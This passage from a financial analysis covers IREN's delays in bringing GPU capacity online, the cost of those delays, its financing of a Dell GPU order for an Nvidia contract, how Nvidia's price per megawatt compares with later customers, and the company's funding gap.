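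There is less evidence on labor. IREN had more than 4,000 people working across its active sites in August and six sites under construction in November. Those totals show how much labor the company needs, but not whether it was short of any. The most likely shortage is of engineers who test large GPU networks, because the Microsoft buildings, the first air-cooled halls and the Nvidia cluster could all need them in early 2027.

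Late delivery is common enough to affect the largest buyers. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, has raised delays in third-party capacity on three calls with analysts, according to 信報財經新聞. Bloomberg, cited in the same report, found that some senior Microsoft executives regretted their neocloud deals and that the company was pulling out of projects it considered risky.

### When capital became the tighter limit

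In August, Roberts told investors, "Signing deals is not the bottleneck in this market; bringing GPUs online is." Later in the call, he described efficient use of capital as a big part of "the next unlock".

By November, capital was limiting IREN's growth. The company cut its planned spending for the fiscal year, which Roberts attributed purely to the state of financial markets. He said demand had never been stronger. If power, chips or construction had been the tightest limit, IREN would have had less reason to slow its spending because of markets.

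An analyst from Goldman Sachs asked why IREN had kept its capacity target for the end of 2027 while spending less. Roberts replied that the cut reflected the pace of investment in sites still under development, which have a combined potential of 35 GW. Early work on such sites costs little, and they need more money as they approach service. By this account, money limits how many new projects IREN can start, while time remains the main limit on those close to completion.

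The Nvidia cluster is in the second group, but it still needs funding. In November, Lewis listed loans for air-cooled GPUs at Childress among IREN's near-term priorities. Contracts with Nvidia and an unnamed leading AI lab would support those loans. So nearly six months after signing with Dell, IREN was still seeking the financing it had said in May it was arranging. Paying Dell from cash instead would leave less for IREN's other projects.

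Delays can also make capital scarcer. IREN prefers to borrow against its Horizon buildings once they are complete and operating steadily, because lenders then offer better terms. A handover in February instead of December could postpone both that borrowing and the revenue. IREN's claim about time-to-compute is strongest for a powered site with a signed customer, and much weaker as an explanation of what was limiting the whole company by November.

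### The cost of a month's delay

A month's delay would either defer about $57 million of Nvidia's payments or lose them, depending on when the five-year term starts. If the term starts at acceptance, the immediate cost is an extra month of interest on idle equipment. If the term has fixed calendar dates, IREN loses the revenue and saves only the cost of running the machines.

The table shows both cases in millions of dollars, assuming that the whole cluster is late after IREN has paid Dell, that IREN has borrowed the full $1.6 billion at 9%, and that running costs are 14% of revenue.

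| Length of delay | Revenue deferred or lost | Extra interest if the term moves | Net loss if the term is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 57 | 12 | 49 |
| 2 months | 113 | 24 | 97 |
| 3 months | 170 | 36 | 146 |
| 6 months | 340 | 72 | 292 |

A fixed term would make delay about four times as expensive. Neither column includes any credits IREN might owe Nvidia for lateness. The equipment also ages while idle, so even if IREN eventually collects all the rent, it will have older machines to offer the next customer. If only one batch in four is late, the figures fall by three quarters.

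The capacity that IREN still has to deliver for its 2026 target should bring in about $250 million a month, nearly half of it from the three remaining Microsoft buildings. The company had warned in August that much of the new capacity would start late in the December quarter, so the delay would mostly reduce revenue in the March quarter.

IREN's shares fell on the morning of 5 November (Moadel, 2026, *IREN Sinks 9% After Report Links It to Microsoft's AI Spending Delay*) and ended the day down 17%. They rose 20% the next day, after IREN had explained the delay and announced new contracts (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding It Up*). The investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald wrote that the quarter had "missed on timing expectations" and cut its share price target from $99 to $47. On 10 November the shares fell again, by about 10%, as more target cuts arrived (Moadel, 2026, *IREN Sinks 10% as Analyst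 Target Cuts Pile Up After Microsoft Delay*). Other neocloud shares were also falling, so these moves do not show how much a month's delay alone affected IREN's share price.

### Where the early-2027 date stands

IREN has not announced a delay to the Nvidia cluster, but it has become less specific about the start date. In May it said the cluster would start in early 2027. In August it said that Nvidia's $700 million of ARR would "ramp in 2027". In November Roberts said that air-cooled work at Childress would go ahead in 2027 and that Nvidia accounted for part of the capacity planned for that year. The later statements don't rule out a start in early 2027.

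The new date of 31 January does not apply to the Nvidia cluster, though late work elsewhere on the campus could delay the cluster. Roberts also said most of IREN's recent contracts were for air-cooled capacity at Childress, so more customers will soon be waiting for halls there.

Dell's shipments would be the best early sign of whether IREN will meet the early-2027 date. If a tranche takes three months from shipping to acceptance, Dell would have to ship the first by the end of December 2026 for it to serve Nvidia by the end of March. IREN could then meet the date with part of the cluster and bring the rest into service during the spring. A three-month delay, like the one at Prince George, would push full service into the summer.

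## What lenders and later customers reveal about the deal

Lenders charged IREN 6% a year to finance machines for Microsoft and 9% to finance machines for less creditworthy customers. The Nvidia contract should bring in enough to repay a loan at either rate, but IREN had not announced a loan for the Dell systems by 4 December 2026. Customers who signed after Nvidia have agreed to pay much more per megawatt.

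### How a GPU loan works

In GPU financing, a company borrows against its GPUs and the customer contract they fulfill. The borrower is usually a subsidiary that owns the machines and receives the customer's payments. Lenders first assess the customer, whose payments will repay the loan, and treat the GPUs as fallback collateral.

IREN's loan for the Microsoft hardware is the best model for a loan on the Nvidia contract. According to MarketBeat, it is a delayed-draw term loan from Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan, meaning the banks committed to a maximum sum that IREN borrows in stages as bills arrive. Microsoft pays IREN's subsidiary for computing, and the subsidiary uses the money to run the machines, pay interest and reduce the debt. It will have repaid the full loan after five years, so the banks do not need the GPUs to be worth anything by then.

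The same structure would suit the Dell order. Dell bills IREN for each tranche, so IREN could borrow for each tranche separately and avoid paying full interest on money it did not yet need.

### What lenders have charged

In the three months to late August 2026, IREN arranged $6.5 billion of GPU financing. The largest part was the $3.6 billion Microsoft loan, at 6.0%. IREN had described the rate as "under 6%" when it announced the banks' commitments in February, according to MarketBeat's *IREN Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

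Another $2.8 billion did not depend on a customer with an investment-grade rating, which rating agencies give to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. Of this, $2.4 billion is a loan that costs 9.0%. The American asset manager Blue Owl (2026) announced on 28 August that funds it manages led the loan. Daniel Roberts said all $2.8 billion was priced in single digits, so the other $0.4 billion costs less than 10%.

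The gap of three percentage points is a rough measure of what weaker customer credit costs IREN, because the two loans also came from different kinds of lender, at different times, for different sites.

Roberts put IREN's average interest cost on the Microsoft hardware at "around 3%", counting Microsoft's $1.9 billion prepayment as cost-free. But 6% interest on $3.6 billion is $216 million a year, or 3.9% of the $5.5 billion total including the prepayment. The prepayment may also have a hidden cost if Microsoft got a lower price in return.

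### The missing Childress loan

IREN said in its May results release that it expected to fund its near-term spending from existing cash, operating cash flow, GPU loans and other financing. In November it was still seeking the loan for the Dell systems.

No completed loan for the purchase had become public by 4 December. IREN would normally have to report a loan of more than $1 billion within four business days, so it had probably not closed by late November. *Рекордное финансирование ИИ-инфраструктуры* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that the Blue Owl loan is for GPUs at a data center in Canada, so it is separate from the Childress purchase.

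IREN has waited longer for financing on the Nvidia contract than it did on the Microsoft one. Its banks had committed to lend three months after it signed the Microsoft contract, whereas the Nvidia contract was six months old in November. One innocent explanation is that IREN chose to combine the Nvidia contract with a later one from an AI lab and borrow against both. It would also have paid fees on a loan it did not yet need.

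Borrowing has since become harder for IREN. Morningstar's *IREN Ltd Analysis* described a tougher credit environment for the company in October, and 信報財經新聞, citing The Information, reported in November that rising loan costs were putting it under pressure. Nvidia's investment-grade credit points toward the 6% end of the range, but the unnamed lab may be less creditworthy. Given that risk and the tighter credit, 6% now looks optimistic, and the rate could exceed 9%.

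### How long the Dell systems take to pay for themselves

Nvidia's payments would equal Dell's bill after about 2.4 years, but IREN has to spend some of that money running the cluster. At the AI cloud segment's 86% gross margin, IREN would keep about $585 million a year and recover the purchase price in 2.7 years. The last 2.3 years of the contract would then bring in about $1.3 billion after running costs.

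That $1.3 billion has to cover several costs that the calculation omits. Interest would take $270–410 million if IREN borrowed 90% of the price. IREN has not disclosed what refitting the halls will cost, but every $100 million would add about two months to the payback period. The money also has to cover tax, repairs outside the warranty and the extra staff for a managed service.

Head-office costs are large too. According to 金融界, IREN spent $224 million on administration and research in the quarter to September, including $63 million of share-based pay. Its adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization were only 29% of revenue. The Nvidia contract should improve that percentage, because IREN can spread most of these costs over more revenue.

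In November, Lewis, the finance chief, gave investors an example that sounds much better than the Nvidia contract. A five-year contract at $20 million per megawatt, with the customer prepaying half the cost of the GPUs, would pay back the GPUs in about 18 months, Ehsan reports. Most of the difference comes from the prepayment. Lewis assumed that the GPUs for a liquid-cooled megawatt cost about $40 million. At an 86% margin, $20 million of revenue leaves $17.2 million a year, so covering the full $40 million would take 2.3 years. The Nvidia contract is only about five months slower than that.

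The Energy Mag reported in August that IREN expected to recover its capital in about two years on recent three-year contracts. That would leave about one year of contracted profit, after which IREN must find new business for the machines.

No one knows what the Dell systems will be worth after five years. The most encouraging evidence is that IREN recently signed new multi-year contracts for its H100s, the Nvidia GPUs that preceded Blackwell, at twice their previous price. Old GPUs can evidently gain value during a shortage. But the Dell systems' contract ends in about 2032, when they will compete with several newer generations for the same electricity. Each 10% of the purchase price that the systems retain would be worth $160 million to IREN.

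### What a loan would cost

Lewis said IREN aims to cover 90% of its GPU spending with loans and prepayments. In August, Roberts had said recent loans and prepayments covered more than 100%, so the lower figure may reflect tighter lending or more caution. At 90%, loans and prepayments would cover $1.44 billion of the Dell order, and IREN would have to find the other $160 million.

The table assumes that Nvidia prepays nothing and that IREN repays the loan in five equal yearly payments. Amounts are in millions of dollars, except in the last row.

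| | Loan at 6% | Loan at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | 342 | 370 |
| Total interest over five years | 269 | 411 |
| Debt left after two years | 914 | 937 |
| Cash after running costs for each $1 of payments | $1.71 | $1.58 |

The higher rate would cost IREN an extra $28 million a year, about 4% of Nvidia's annual payments. That would make the deal less profitable, but the amount is too small to determine whether the deal made money.

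With either loan, IREN would have well over the $1.05 of cash per $1 of payments that lenders require on the Microsoft loan. Even if running costs doubled to 28% of revenue, IREN would still have $1.32 for each $1 due on the loan at 9%.

Losing Nvidia would be far more damaging than a higher rate. If Nvidia left after two years and IREN rented the machines to others at half the price, revenue would fall to $340 million a year. Running costs would stay at about $95 million, leaving $245 million to meet payments of $342–370 million. IREN would have to find another $100–125 million or so a year elsewhere, or default. Lenders will therefore care a great deal about when Nvidia can terminate the contract, which IREN has not disclosed.

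### The price of a megawatt

If the Nvidia cluster's 60 MW is gross capacity and its PUE is 1.1, about 54.5 MW reaches the computers, and Nvidia would pay about $12.5 million a year for each IT megawatt. A PUE of 1.2 would raise this to $13.6 million. If the 60 MW is IT capacity, the price would be $11.3 million.

| Contract | Length | Yearly price per IT MW | Prepayment as a share of GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|
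| Microsoft, November 2025 | 5 years on average | $9.7 million | 33% |
| Nvidia, May 2026 | 5 years | About $12.5 million | None stated |
| Recent contracts, August 2026 | 3 years | More than $20 million | 45–55% |
| Quarter to September 2026 | 3 years | $19–23 million | Not stated |
| Quarter to September 2026 | 5 years | About $17 million | Not stated |
| Announced in November 2026 | 5 years | About $22 million | 90% |
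| Announced in November 2026 | Short term | More than $40 million | Not stated |

The five-year contracts are the fairest comparison. Customers in the September quarter paid about 36% more per megawatt than Nvidia, and the customer announced in November is paying about 76% more. The Nvidia cluster would earn about $1.2 billion more over five years at the September-quarter price of $17 million per megawatt, and about $2.6 billion more at the November price of $22 million.

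Price per megawatt is an imperfect measure. Cape Fear Advisors point out that IREN calculates it from its own assumptions about power consumption, and that newer, more expensive chips raise the figure on their own. Nvidia pays nearly 30% more than Microsoft per megawatt but probably only about 8% more per GPU-hour, because the liquid-cooled Microsoft buildings have more power for each GPU.

Hardware costs explain part of the gap with later customers. Dell's bill comes to about $29 million per IT megawatt, compared with $40 million for the GPUs in Lewis's liquid-cooled example. The next table subtracts hardware costs from five years of revenue, in millions of dollars per IT megawatt, using Lewis's figure for the later contracts.

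| | Nvidia | Contract at $17 million | Contract at $22 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over five years | 62 | 85 | 110 |
| Running costs, at 14% | −9 | −12 | −15 |
| GPU hardware | −29 | −40 | −40 |
| Left before other costs | 24 | 33 | 55 |

Even with more expensive GPUs, the later contracts leave more money per megawatt, which matters because IREN has a limited amount of ready power. But Lewis's example also includes $20 million per megawatt for a new data center, while the Nvidia cluster is going into a hall that IREN already owns. A building should outlast several sets of GPUs, so it would be too harsh to charge all $20 million to the first five years, but doing so would reduce the middle column to $13 million, below Nvidia's $24 million. Many of IREN's recent contracts are for air-cooled capacity at Childress, where both the hardware and the building should cost less than in Lewis's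 example, so the gap may be wider than the table shows.

### What prepayments are worth

A prepayment works like a loan to IREN that the customer gets back in computing. Microsoft agreed to pay 20% of the contract value before delivery of each tranche, and IREN credits that money against Microsoft's bills after the first two years. The 20% equals about a third of the GPU cost, so it is not directly comparable to the 90% that IREN announced in November.

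Cape Fear Advisors used Lewis's example to convert the newer figure into a share of the contract. Ninety percent of $40 million is $36 million, about a third of the $110 million that a customer would pay over five years at $22 million a megawatt. By this measure, the new customer is paying about 1.6 times as much upfront as Microsoft, compared with 2.7 times when measured against GPU costs.

These customers' terms are also harder to check than Microsoft's. IREN filed the Microsoft contract with regulators but announced the later prepayments only in press releases and on calls. It has not named the November customer or stated the contract's size, and it defined the spending covered differently in July, August and November.

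A prepayment makes loan payments easier to cover in the early years but harder in the later ones. IREN was aiming for a project margin of 85% on the Microsoft contract, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *IREN Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. At that margin, Microsoft's fees would at first provide about $1.93 for each $1 of loan payments, falling to about $1.18 if IREN spreads the credits evenly over the last three years. Without a prepayment, Nvidia's payments would not shrink in this way, but IREN would have to borrow more at the start.

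### Too early, or a discount for good credit?

Nvidia's credit helps IREN, but lower interest explains little of the lower price. If Nvidia's credit reduced the loan rate from 9% to 6%, IREN would save about $0.5 million a year per IT megawatt. The price gap with the September quarter's five-year contracts is about $4.5 million.

The risk of default is a better reason for IREN to accept less from Nvidia. Roberts said in November that customers with lower credit ratings tended to make higher prepayments, so the 90% prepayment may partly reflect doubts about whether the customer can pay for five years. Even so, a customer paying $17 million would give IREN as much revenue in about three years and eight months as Nvidia will in five years. A customer paying $22 million would do so in two years and ten months. If the customer then defaulted, IREN would still have the machines and might find another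 customer for them.

Timing is probably the bigger factor. Nvidia signed in May, before most of the year's price increases, and agreed to pay well more than Microsoft had six months earlier. IREN still had $1.3 billion of planned annual revenue not yet under contract, and could not know how fast prices would rise. It also agreed the Dell price within two weeks, which protected it from most of the later rise in hardware costs unless Dell can pass some on. IREN signed too early to get the best price, but the deal was reasonable given what it knew in May, and the partnership with Nvidia may have been worth some of the difference.

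### The funding gap

The missing loan matters more because IREN is short of committed funding for its other projects. In November it planned to spend another $15 billion by the end of June 2027. Cash and committed funding covered $9 billion, and the other $6 billion depended on market conditions. EconoTimes still reported the same gap on 4 December.

IREN has not said whether the Dell order is already funded, but at least part of it is probably in the unfunded $6 billion. IREN says it has funding for its target of more than $4 billion in ARR, subject to conditions, but that target excludes the Nvidia cluster. A loan for 90% of the Dell order would cover almost a quarter of the $6 billion.

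Without a loan, IREN could pay Dell from cash. It had $5.8 billion at the end of September, but about $2.3 billion was restricted, mostly for other GPU projects. The Dell order would use about 45% of the remaining $3.5 billion. IREN spent about $5 billion on capital projects in the September quarter, and its plans require roughly the same amount in each of the next three quarters.

IREN's existing debt is less urgent. The company owed $10.2 billion at the end of September, mostly in low-interest convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. Most of the debt is not due until 2032 or later. But net debt rose from $216 million to $4.4 billion in three months.

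Selling shares has become a very expensive alternative. To raise $1.6 billion, IREN would have needed to issue about 30 million shares at the May price of $52.71, but about 114 million at the late November price of $14.05. The Dell order equaled about a fifth of IREN's $7.5 billion market value in early November.

Most of the fall was common to neoclouds. Between 30 September and 6 November, IREN fell 47%, CoreWeave 47% and Nebius 45%, according to Cape Fear Advisors, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 8.5%. IREN's shares moved by at least 8% on ten of the last 18 trading days in that period. Investors were evidently repricing neoclouds as a group, and the news about Microsoft's delayed buildings added to the volatility.

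Microsoft's attitude to these suppliers is one reason for the concern. *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Microsoft was pulling out of projects it considered risky and debating whether to sign new cloud agreements. *Microsoft recorta neoclouds* (Blanco, 2026) summarizes a CNBC report that Microsoft wanted to concentrate on a few main suppliers while it built more of its own capacity.

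Microsoft is still bound by its existing contract. But it accounts for 47% of IREN's backlog and Nvidia for another 17%, so lenders have few other customers with strong credit to rely on. If Microsoft signs less new business with neoclouds, IREN will depend more on AI developers, whose contracts it has financed at 9%.

### Management's reply

Roberts said financial markets, not weak demand, were behind the lower spending plan, and he cited the week's new contracts as evidence, including the 90% prepayment and the doubled H100 price. He said IREN would not pursue growth at any cost. He also contrasted IREN with neoclouds that rent their buildings, saying it owns its land and data centers and has not signed a $100 billion contract with an AI lab.

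Management also listed ways it could raise $12–15 billion, at least twice the funding gap, without selling shares or convertible bonds. At the end of September, IREN had $6 billion of data centers not pledged to any lender, and it expected to have $10 billion by June 2027. It could also borrow against $6 billion of unpledged GPUs and the payments from its customer contracts.

The owned assets are an advantage, and the new contracts are good evidence of demand. But $4 billion of the data center assets did not exist in September, and IREN has to spend money to build them before it can borrow against them. Lenders also had not committed to any of the $12–15 billion.

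Roberts said IREN could be patient because the disruption in financial markets was unlikely to last. IREN can wait at sites where construction has barely begun, and it has deliberately not bought all the GPUs it will need for next year. It is much less able to wait on the Dell order, because payment is due within 30 days of each shipment regardless of credit conditions. Its most practical fallback is to pay Dell from cash and borrow against the cluster once Nvidia is using it, when lenders would no longer have to worry about late delivery.
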